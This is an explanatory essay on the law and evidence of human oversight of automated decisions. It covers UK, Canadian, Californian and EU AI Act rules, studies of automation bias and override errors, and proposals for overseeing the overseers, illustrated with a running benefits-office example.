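The UK rewrote its rule on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act's sixth set of commencement regulations (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026, but earlier decisions that already carried the old safeguards keep them. The new Article 22A of the UK GDPR (the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016)) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

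The UK has abandoned its general prohibition on fully automated significant decisions. Restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data. Organisations may fully automate other significant decisions if they inform people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. The ICO describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance and Sets Expectations* (2026).

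Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful when someone with suitable training and the authority to change the outcome reviews the relevant data before the decision takes effect. This has to happen in every case, so spot checks are not enough. If the benefits office reviewed only every twentieth file, 950 of its 1,000 monthly decisions would still be solely automated.

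The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports this problem among employers that use automated recruitment tools, most of which thought the tools only supported human decisions. In one case study, a manager received red, amber and green scores, concentrated on the green candidates and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made the final click. A recruitment process can therefore make solely automated decisions about the candidates it rejects, even if a person decides on those it favours.

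The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets out separate standards for review after a decision. The reviewer should consider both the original data and any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation must respond within one month, or within three if the case is complex. It should also track the outcomes, because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. Reviews requested by individuals can therefore help the organisation find errors that affect others.

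These criteria are not yet settled. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account.

Canada avoids much of the threshold problem. Its federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, covers systems that assist officials' judgment as well as those that replace it, so an office cannot escape the directive by adding a caseworker. Departments assign each system one of four impact levels, based partly on how lasting and reversible the effects of its decisions are. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels. This does not guarantee that the human thinks independently,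 and the protection depends heavily on how accurately the department assesses its own system.

California's privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment where technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

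Businesses must generally let people opt out of such automation in advance, unless they offer an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The business chooses which to offer, so a job applicant who would prefer a human from the start may get one only after a rejection. The regulations apply to businesses, so they would not help someone whose claim was refused by a public benefits office.

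### Who can invoke the rule, when, and with what remedy?

The woman with the late wages can exercise a right to human review herself. If the software alone refused her claim, she can ask the office to have a person review the decision, send a letter from her employer and contest the result. If the office ignores her, she can complain to the data protection authority, and the CJEU confirmed in SCHUFA that courts may fully review the authority's decision. The GDPR also lets her sue the office directly and claim compensation if a breach caused her damage. She is not guaranteed the benefit, because the reviewer must be able to change the decision but does not have to.

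A right to a human decision or human review generally becomes useful to a person only after a refusal, when their rent may already be overdue. They also have to know that software made the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it.

A design duty, such as the one in Article 14 of the AI Act, applies earlier and does not require her to act. Once Article 14 takes effect, a regulator could require the software company to correct a confusing interface even if no claimant had complained, which would protect all 1,000 people who apply each month. The regulator could also fine the company or have the system withdrawn from the market. The woman may report a suspected breach, but the AI Act does not entitle her to have her claim reconsidered.

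Some rules combine features of both. Because Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, an authority can enforce it without waiting for a victim. The passenger-records case did not need a victim either. *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* explains that Belgian law allowed a human rights association to challenge the legislation directly. The UK has moved from a prohibition to a right of challenge, which leaves more of the enforcement to individuals.

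The Canadian directive resembles a design duty, since departments answer to the government for complying with it. A person who wants to overturn a decision must use ordinary appeals or judicial review. California's regulations provide for an appeal to a human, but consumers cannot sue a business that breaks the rules and must rely on the state's privacy agency or attorney general to act.

Individual rights can also take a long time to enforce. OQ complained to the data protection authority in Hesse in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023 that Article 22 could cover her credit score. By then, according to SCHUFA, the company had erased the score.

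## Do human overseers prevent bad decisions?

Overseers sometimes prevent bad decisions, but much less reliably than lawmakers assume. They correct some of a system's errors but also override some outputs that were right. In experiments where the system was better at the task than people, the two together did worse on average than the system alone. The most encouraging results come from studies in which people had relevant information that the system lacked.

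### The comparison that the law needs

Article 14 of the AI Act aims to reduce the risks of a high-risk system. To find out whether an overseer does this, a researcher has to compare the system's results with and without the overseer. The benefits office would count how many decisions would be wrong if every recommendation took effect automatically, and how many are still wrong after the caseworkers' review.

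Many studies compare people who receive AI advice with people who do not. That comparison helps an office decide whether to buy the software, but it does not show whether adding a caseworker makes the software safer. Suppose caseworkers get 12% of claims wrong on their own, the software gets 5% wrong, and caseworkers using the software get 6% wrong. A study comparing caseworkers with and without the software would find that it halved their error rate, but the office would make fewer mistakes by letting the software decide alone.

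In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) warn against confusing three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and how its advice affects judges' decisions. A tool can outperform judges without improving their decisions, for example because they ignore it. The three questions leave out how a judge using the tool compares with the tool alone, probably because courts do not let the tools decide by themselves.

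### How an overseer can add errors

Whether oversight reduces errors depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. The overseer then removes *e·d* errors per decision and adds *(1 − e)·f*. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

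*e·d > (1 − e)·f*

Suppose the benefits system gets 5% of its 1,000 monthly recommendations wrong, and caseworkers correct 40% of its errors but wrongly override 3% of its correct recommendations. They fix 20 of the 50 errors but overturn an average of 28.5 of the 950 correct recommendations, so the office ends up with about 58 wrong decisions a month instead of 50. The caseworkers do harm even though they correct errors at a much higher rate than they introduce them, because the system's correct recommendations outnumber its errors 19 to 1.

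The more accurate the system, the less room there is for wrong overrides. The table keeps the same caseworkers and changes only the system.

| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 without overseer | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors with overseer | Highest *f* at which oversight breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 | 10% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 | 4.4% |
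| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 0.4% |

These caseworkers reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than about 7% of the time. If the software company cuts its product's error rate from 10% to 1%, the same review stops reducing errors and becomes the main source of them. An overseer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, so that *d* equals *f*, helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time. In the passenger-records case, officials rejected the matches for at least five out of six people, so almost any serious review would have removed more errors than it added.

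Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If correcting an error prevents harm *c₁* on average and a wrong override causes harm *c₂*, oversight reduces harm when *e·d·c₁ > (1 − e)·f·c₂*. For the 5% system, this means that correcting an error must prevent at least 1.43 times as much harm as a wrong override causes.

That could easily be true in the benefits office. Suppose all 20 corrections reverse wrongful refusals that would have left people unable to pay rent, while the wrong overrides approve claims the office should have refused, and it can later recover the money. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful approval, the caseworkers do more good than harm despite the extra errors. They do more harm than good if they mostly refuse people whom the system had rightly approved. A study that reports only total errors therefore cannot show whether an overseer reduces risk as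 the AI Act defines it, which includes the severity of harm.

### The claim that people cannot do the task

Koulu warned in 2020 that policymakers were ignoring research on how poorly humans control automated systems. Green (2022) developed this criticism in full in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 documents from around the world that mandate or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, 8 were policy guidance, and 10 concerned two controversial kinds of risk tool used in American criminal justice and child welfare.

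Green sorted the documents by the kind of human oversight they require. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive and all ten documents on the risk tools, emphasise that a human must keep discretion over the decision. The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful". He found that policymakers often appeal to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects them.

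Green's central claim is that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. He cites evidence of automation bias, which lowers *d*. People miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice even though other information contradicts it. Other studies he cites suggest that *f* is high. People struggle to judge how accurate a prediction is, so they discount good advice and rely on bad advice. Most policies treat the authority to override as essential, but Green argues that it may just let people make the result worse. He also argues that an unreliable safeguard does further damage by making governments feel safe adopting flawed tools.

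Green's evidence is a good reason to doubt any law that depends on human oversight working, but it is weaker support for the claim that oversight cannot work. His sources include experiments with laypeople as well as studies of professionals, and poor performance under existing arrangements does not show that nobody could do better under different ones. Green also cites a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use a score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A 2020 evaluation found that they had overridden many of the tool's errors. He proposes that agencies prove a particular form of oversight works before they rely on it, which would make little sense if no form could work.

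### How combinations of people and AI perform on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) later tested the general claim on a larger scale in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooling more than 100 recent experiments with many kinds of task and system. They compared each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI. On average, the combinations scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

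This benchmark is stricter than the one the law needs, because when people are better at a task than the AI, a combination could do worse than the people alone and still improve on the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that when humans outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed humans, adding humans made the results worse than the AI's alone.

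This pattern is what the arithmetic predicts, and it is awkward for oversight laws. An organisation often adopts a system because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, and adding the staff back then tends to reduce performance. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) concludes that better models may lead to worse combined results. Oversight laws mostly concern decisions, and the paper points out that the losses in the 2024 analysis arose in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

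A newer estimate is somewhat worse. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis that is updated as studies appear, with AI agents finding the papers, extracting the results and combining them under a preregistered protocol. In its October 2026 version, combinations again did worse than the better of humans or AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps a good deal with the earlier one, so the result does not establish that combinations have deteriorated since 2024. The minimal human involvement in the analysis is also a reason for some caution, but two more years of research have not reversed the earlier finding.

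Neither average is much help in predicting how well oversight will work in a particular office. The experiments cover human-AI combinations in general, not only people assigned to catch a system's mistakes, and Vaccaro and colleagues stress how much the effects varied. An overseer may do far better or worse than average, depending on whether she overrides the system too often, follows it too often, or has something useful to add.

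### Overriding a system that is right

For years, American judges have used risk scores, mostly simple statistical formulas based on factors such as age and criminal history. Judges who see a score before a bail hearing can disregard it, and they often do.

Green argues that when human overseers override an algorithm, they typically do so in harmful ways. He cites studies from several US jurisdictions, published between 2006 and 2021, in which judges frequently overrode risk-assessment tools' recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the scores widened racial disparities in pretrial detention. If these findings are right, giving judges discretion did not correct the tools' biases and may have added new ones.

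Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are more cautious about the same field. They find that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, that judges often override them, and that there is only limited evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions. Overrides are much easier to count than to evaluate, largely because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released.

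An observant judge also has considerable room to improve on pretrial risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a 2021 review of six such tools that measured how well each one ranks people by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The studies Green cites suggest that many judges did not improve on the tools, but part of the disagreement is about values. A judge who detains more people may prevent some crimes but also jail others who would have committed none, and counting errors cannot settle how to weigh the two.

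The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested overseers more directly in an experiment on discrimination in hiring and lending, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train random forests, machine-learning models that combine many decision trees. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and the "fair" models could not.

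In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned them to decide alone, with the fair AI or with the generic AI. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who performed well or repaid more. The researchers had warned those who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

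The warning made no visible difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, according to an abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Professionals without AI tended to favour women and German applicants. The fair AI removed the gender preference but not the preference for Germans. The generic AI, which strongly favoured men, turned the preference for women into discrimination against them and also disadvantaged Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

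In interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A caseworker who believes her managers want fewer approvals may similarly put their wishes ahead of the interests the law expects her to protect.

The experiment also casts doubt on participants' judgment about performance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Participants overrode it so often that those with AI earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow a system's advice, rather than to automation bias. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kinds of applicant they preferred, and they followed the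 generic AI more often when it shared their preferences.

However, earning less is not always a failure of oversight. In the lending task, leaving out gender and nationality lowered the model's measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%. An overseer who rejects an accurate but discriminatory recommendation may therefore predict repayment less well and still do what Article 14 intends. By ignoring so much of the generic system's advice, the participants probably reduced the effect of its bias towards men. But they did not reduce it enough to prevent discrimination, and they lost much of the system's accuracy.

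### Following a system that is wrong

People can also defer too much. Green cites a 2020 evaluation of live facial recognition in London, in which police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. The officers were supposed to verify each match and did not have to accept it.

In an experiment reported by Physician's Weekly (2023), Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues asked clinicians to judge why patients in nine written cases had acute respiratory failure. Standard AI models made the clinicians' diagnoses more accurate, but systematically biased models made them less accurate than without AI. The clinicians therefore failed to filter out the bad advice, though this does not show whether they did better than the biased model alone.

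A study of knee scans allows both comparisons. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 Chinese hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 MRI scans. The AI was a deep-learning image classifier that showed its diagnosis and a confidence level. Each clinician read the scans once with the AI and once without it, in a randomly assigned order, with a 14-day break in between. Beforehand, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI completely.

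Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI. But in 132 of the 8,000 assisted readings, a clinician who had been right without the AI accepted its wrong diagnosis. These cases of automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made with the AI. Specialists made this error an average of 1.6 times each, compared with 4.5 times for clinicians without sports-medicine training. The researchers interviewed 20 of the participants, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. Overseers' confidence that they would notice a mistake is therefore poor evidence that they would.

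The published breakdown of the readings is evidence against Green on the question that matters for oversight, although the overall result looks like strong support. The AI alone was wrong in about 9.1% of readings. Clinicians who saw those wrong diagnoses still gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time (*d* was roughly 67%), and they abandoned a correct AI diagnosis in fewer than 1% of cases. Per 1,000 readings, the clinicians corrected about 61 of the AI's 91 errors and added six, leaving 36.

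Overseers can be very useful on balance even if automation bias is common among them. When the AI was wrong and a clinician had been right without it, the AI misled the clinician about a quarter of the time. Yet even clinicians without sports-medicine training were right 95.5% of the time with the AI, compared with 79% on their own and about 91% for the AI alone. In the meta-analyses, by contrast, adding weaker humans to a stronger AI made results worse on average.

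The study's favourable result came from conditions that helped the clinicians. They could see everything they needed on the scan and in the patient's history, whereas a caseworker cannot tell from a payslip that an employer paid late. The clinicians also had only one question to answer, knew when the AI was unsure, and were not treating real patients or dealing with other work. Two of the study's authors worked for the AI's developer, and three held a patent on the model.

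### When people know something the system does not

The best evidence from real decisions comes from child protection. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a US county with a sample of 4,681. In that county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for each family and investigate about 30%.

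For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a statistical model that scored each child from 1 to 20. The model used past child-welfare records to predict how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. The workers did not have to look at or follow the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

Children were admitted to hospital for injuries 21% less often when the teams had access to the tool for their families. The teams did not investigate more families overall, so they seem to have chosen better which ones to investigate. They also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, with no clear increase in harm. This last finding is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

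The social workers did not achieve this by following the score mechanically, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool saved them from searching through old records and let them concentrate on matters the score did not capture, such as family structure and recent changes in circumstances. For example, a family's long history with the agency may produce a high score even when the caller's current concern is minor. The workers also had to decide whether an investigation would help, while the tool estimated only how much danger a child was in.

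The trial compared workers with and without the tool. Letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills modelled what it would have done. They estimated that workers with the tool would probably have outperformed the algorithm alone in both preventing harm and treating groups fairly, and would have protected Hispanic and low-income children from disproportionate investigation. This is the comparison needed to judge an oversight law, but the result comes from modelling rather than a randomised test, so it deserves less confidence than the fall in injuries.

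Evidence from college advising supports a similar point about information. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines a Georgia State University programme that gave advisers automated warnings about students at risk. The university randomly assigned 1,037 students who entered in 2016 to either this programme or ordinary advising. Students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher after four years and a graduation rate 7% higher after six years.

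The researchers examined records of 5,269 meetings to find out whether the advisers contributed information that an algorithm would have lacked. They tested whether the advisers' choices were still related to students' later results after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. This was true of five kinds of intervention, and the researchers estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers' notes show what they had learned by talking to students, including money problems, career plans and difficulties at home.

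This is evidence that the advisers' discretion was useful, but not quite that human oversight succeeded. Passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it, as Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge. The advisers were also choosing how to help students rather than catching a system's errors. Of the 11 institutions in the wider trial, only Georgia State saw significant benefits, so the result may depend on local staff and resources.

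Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of judges helps explain why human discretion works in some places and fails in others. Judges can see relevant things that the data omit, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, but they are also swayed by noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or their own tiredness. An override based on relevant information missing from the data can improve on the system's decision, while one based on noise mostly adds errors. The professionals in the hiring experiment saw the same six characteristics of each applicant as the generic AI, so they had little to add except their own preferences. The social workers, by contrast, had the caller's allegation and each other's knowledge of the family.

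If the benefits caseworker sees only the payslips and the declared income, he has the same information as the system and will probably analyse it less consistently. But if he speaks to the claimant or her employer, he learns something that the system lacks. A telephone call that serves the process-oriented goal could therefore also serve the output-oriented one, provided he uses what he hears.

### Would the results last?

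Most of this evidence comes from short experiments, whereas a caseworker may use the same system for years. Her values of *d* and *f* will probably change over that time. She may come to trust the system too much, grow tired of its warnings, or learn which kinds of file it usually gets wrong.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 took any account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Averaging results over a whole trial can hide these changes. If a tool helps at first but people gradually stop checking it, the trial may show a benefit that no longer exists by the time an organisation adopts the tool.

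Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising individual cases can also bias the estimated effect of the tool, because the same person handles some cases with it and some without, and may carry habits from one to the other. This could in principle have affected the child-protection trial, which randomised families rather than social workers.

They suggest measuring the effect of first using a tool separately from the effect of becoming used to it, and testing how people perform when they lose it. A caseworker who has relied on recommendations for a year may have become worse at assessing claims herself. That would matter if she decided the system was malfunctioning and switched it off, as Article 14 requires that she be able to do, because she would then have to decide the remaining claims without it.

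## What would an overseer need in order to prevent harm?

An overseer can prevent harm only if she can change the result, knows when to change it, is alert enough to act and wants to do the job properly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive these four conditions from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so the conditions suit a goal defined by results, such as preventing harm. An office can often meet the first condition by changing its software or rules. The other three depend on workload, training and incentives, and the usual remedies are less effective than they seem.

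### Four conditions and how each can fail

The first condition, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power, is that the overseer can affect the system or its consequences. An option that only seems to do so, such as a broken stop button, does not count. A caseworker lacks causal power if he can mark a refusal as wrong but the letter goes out anyway. The power needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a university admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations and report problems to the provider.

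The second condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it. The caseworker has the power to approve the claim from the woman with the late wages, but he sees no reason to do so because he does not know that her employer paid two months at once. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the AI Act covers the overseer's understanding of a system's output but does not mention its input, where the problem in her case began.

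The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. A severely sleep-deprived person may lack it, and so may a healthy person doing a task so dull that attention inevitably drifts, such as monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles. A caseworker on his 900th file of the month may have the payslips open and not take them in.

Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have all the power, knowledge and self-control he needs, and use them to override the system's high rankings of applicants of colour. A milder and probably more common case is a caseworker who has an incentive to reject applications because their manager praises low approval rates.

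All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough. The conditions also depend on one another, since giving an overseer more power without better knowledge may only lead to more wrong overrides.

Fink's three markers of effective oversight are authority, comprehension and environment. Authority corresponds roughly to causal power, and comprehension to epistemic access. Environment has no exact counterpart, but working conditions affect both alertness and motivation. Her list is easier for managers to use because it covers things they can change, such as shift length, and doesn't require them to inspect intentions. However, a caseworker who has training, time and full authority but dislikes claimants could meet all three markers. The AI Act has much the same gap. Sterz and colleagues find little in it that corresponds to fitting intentions,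 because it regulates conduct rather than motives.

### Why the usual remedies fall short

Explanations can make people rely on a system more even when it is wrong, so having a system explain its recommendations may not be enough to help an overseer who knows too little. In a 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

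Suppose the benefits system refuses a claim and displays the reason "payslips exceed declared income by €1,800". The caseworker can confirm this in seconds, and that may convince him the refusal is right, even though the reason doesn't show what information the system lacked. A note that two months' wages arrived on the same day would be more useful, because he could ask the employer about it.

A second difficulty, which Sterz and colleagues note, is that automation bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A caseworker using a system with a 1% error rate sees 99 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so he comes to see checking as a waste of time.

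Warning people about automation bias does not remove it. The clinicians in the study of knee scans had been warned and still accepted some wrong diagnoses. After a warning, the caseworker knows that he may be too trusting, but not which of today's 50 files he should distrust. Training overseers with real errors made by the system can help more, as can showing them how confident the system is, though Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on both as inconsistent.

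An office can also make caseworkers form their own view before they see the recommendation. This addresses anchoring, the tendency to notice mainly the information that fits a number or judgment one has already seen. According to Sterz and colleagues, this step partly counters anchoring, but people like the system less. Forming a view first also takes up much of the time that the software was meant to save.

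Another approach saves time by sending people only the uncertain cases. The system produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has several, a human picks from them. Sterz and colleagues report that restricting people's choices in this way has improved accuracy on certain tasks. The approach would not help the woman with the late wages if refusal was the only answer the system produced from her payslips, because no caseworker would see her file.

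Time pressure limits every remedy that involves thinking. A caseworker who works 160 hours a month and handles all 1,000 claims has less than ten minutes for each. If the system marks 300 for refusal and he spends 20 minutes telephoning each of those claimants, he has an average of 3.6 minutes per claim for all other work on the 1,000 claims.

Overseers also need the right incentives. Making them justify their decisions may make them more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that this can backfire if only overrides require a report. A caseworker who has a well-founded doubt but cannot easily put it into writing may then accept a bad recommendation. The office could ask for a short reason whether he accepts or overrides the recommendation, but this would take even more of his time.

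### The Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find nothing in the drafting history to explain why legislators chose only this one. An opinion of the European Parliament mentioned experiments suggesting that misplaced confidence can give AI designed for a supporting role more autonomy than intended, but the final recitals leave this out.

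On a narrow reading, the software company could meet the duty by adding a sentence to its manual stating that people tend to trust computers too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do just that. They argue that, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers must take measures that make the bias less likely. This stricter reading fits the Act's aim better, given how little warnings seem to achieve, but Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the legislators may have considered awareness sufficient.

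The Act also mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, even though the provider controls only some of its causes, namely the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls workload, training and much of the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that the deployer's duty to ensure competence, training and support also covers the bias, at least for the causes the deployer controls.

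Providers could also make caseworkers too distrustful. If a system flagged every recommendation as doubtful, caseworkers would override more of its correct outputs, which would harm the office and the claimants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the focus on this one bias may reflect a preference for human autonomy. The legislators may have minded a person wrongly rejecting a recommendation less than a person wrongly following one. That would bring a concern about how decisions are made into a provision about risk. This is a guess, though, because the drafting history contains so little on the question. And a claimant who wrongly lost her benefit would be no better off just because a human made the mistake.

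A breach would be hard to prove. One wrong refusal does not establish automation bias, since a careful caseworker might have made the same mistake. Psychologists usually infer the bias from many decisions in an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and how quickly they decided. Laux and Ruschemeier would also like the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Providers would then have to keep up with the evidence on other biases too, including algorithm aversion.

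The oversight duty applies only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give such a system far more influence than the provider intended.

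### When the overseer is also the decision-maker

Many organisations will want the person who uses a system to oversee it too, since she already reads its outputs. These two roles can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness. If she can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper, she cannot do both jobs well.

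A court that deploys a high-risk system has to assign somebody to oversee it. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) examines the skills, duties, motives and biases that judges bring to this work and concludes that they cannot do it alone, although the judges who use the system are obvious candidates because they have legal training and can depart from any recommendation.

A judge sees only her own cases, and if a tool slightly overstates the risk posed by defendants from one district, no single file will reveal it. She may also be reluctant to report a fault in a recommendation she has just adopted in a judgment, because she would be reporting her own mistake. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) adds that judges may lack full control over the systems they use, and proposes dedicated oversight bodies so that responsibility does not rest solely with judges. *Judges-in-the-loop?*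 would still involve judges in oversight, but in a different way.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* makes a similar separation in medicine. In its example, radiologists use a tool that detects bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance. Courts cannot simply copy this arrangement, because an official who reviews how often each judge departs from a tool's recommendations could put pressure on the judges' decisions. An oversight body could avoid this by examining the tool's outputs across many cases and leaving individual judgments to the appeal courts, but it might then fail to notice a judge who follows the tool blindly.

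### Who oversees the overseers?

In his earlier work, Laux divided overseers by when they can affect a decision. First-degree overseers can change the initial decision, while second-degree overseers can only correct it afterwards. At Meta, the moderators who decide whether a post stays online are first-degree overseers. The company's Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree overseer. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

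People who oversee individual decisions and auditors who review the system may both lack competence or have the wrong incentives, but in different ways. A doctor needs medical knowledge to question a recommended treatment, whereas an auditor checking the same system for bias may need statistics more. A caseworker may be short of time, while an outside auditor may be lenient with a company that could hire her again.

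Laux's solution borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Laux adapts this idea into six principles, intended mainly for public bodies:

- Justification: the body gives reasons for using the system and evidence that its overseers are competent.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they depend less on any one client.
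- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bad motives to prevail.
- Limited competence of institutions: no oversight body has unlimited powers, and other bodies can check it.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can appeal or go to court when oversight fails.
- Transparency: the public can find out whether a human is really involved, how the oversight works and how well the overseers perform.

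The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors may improve their incentives but reduce competence, because an auditor who leaves after two years takes her knowledge of the system with her. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. Laux thinks that the Act's two-person check for biometric identification may guard against bad motives, but that two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgments.

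He is more confident that the principles improve incentives than that they improve competence. The principles rest mostly on democratic theory, not on trials of AI oversight. A small benefits office could not have a panel review every file, but it could publish how often its caseworkers correct the system and let claimants appeal.

### Proof before use

Green would put the main check before a public body starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and support any planned human oversight with evidence, if necessary from new experiments. The justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could go ahead. The economist Johannes Walter makes a narrower proposal, to rely on human oversight only where tests show that it works. If caseworkers were excellent at catching errors but the public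 did not want software to assess benefit claims, a benefits office would pass Walter's test but could still fail Green's.

Cost is a serious objection to both. To learn how many errors its caseworkers catch, the benefits office has to know the right answer in each file. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, someone would have to reinvestigate 1,000 files to find about 50 errors. At an hour per file, this would take about six full-time staff a month. If the caseworkers had caught 20 of the 50, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from just over a quarter to just over a half. A major software update might then make the result obsolete.

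Delay can also do harm. The child-protection tool that seems to have reduced injuries could not have helped anyone while officials waited for permission to use it. But the county found this reduction through a randomised trial, which shows that an agency can test a system while some people already benefit from it. Green's proposal would probably need to allow such trials.

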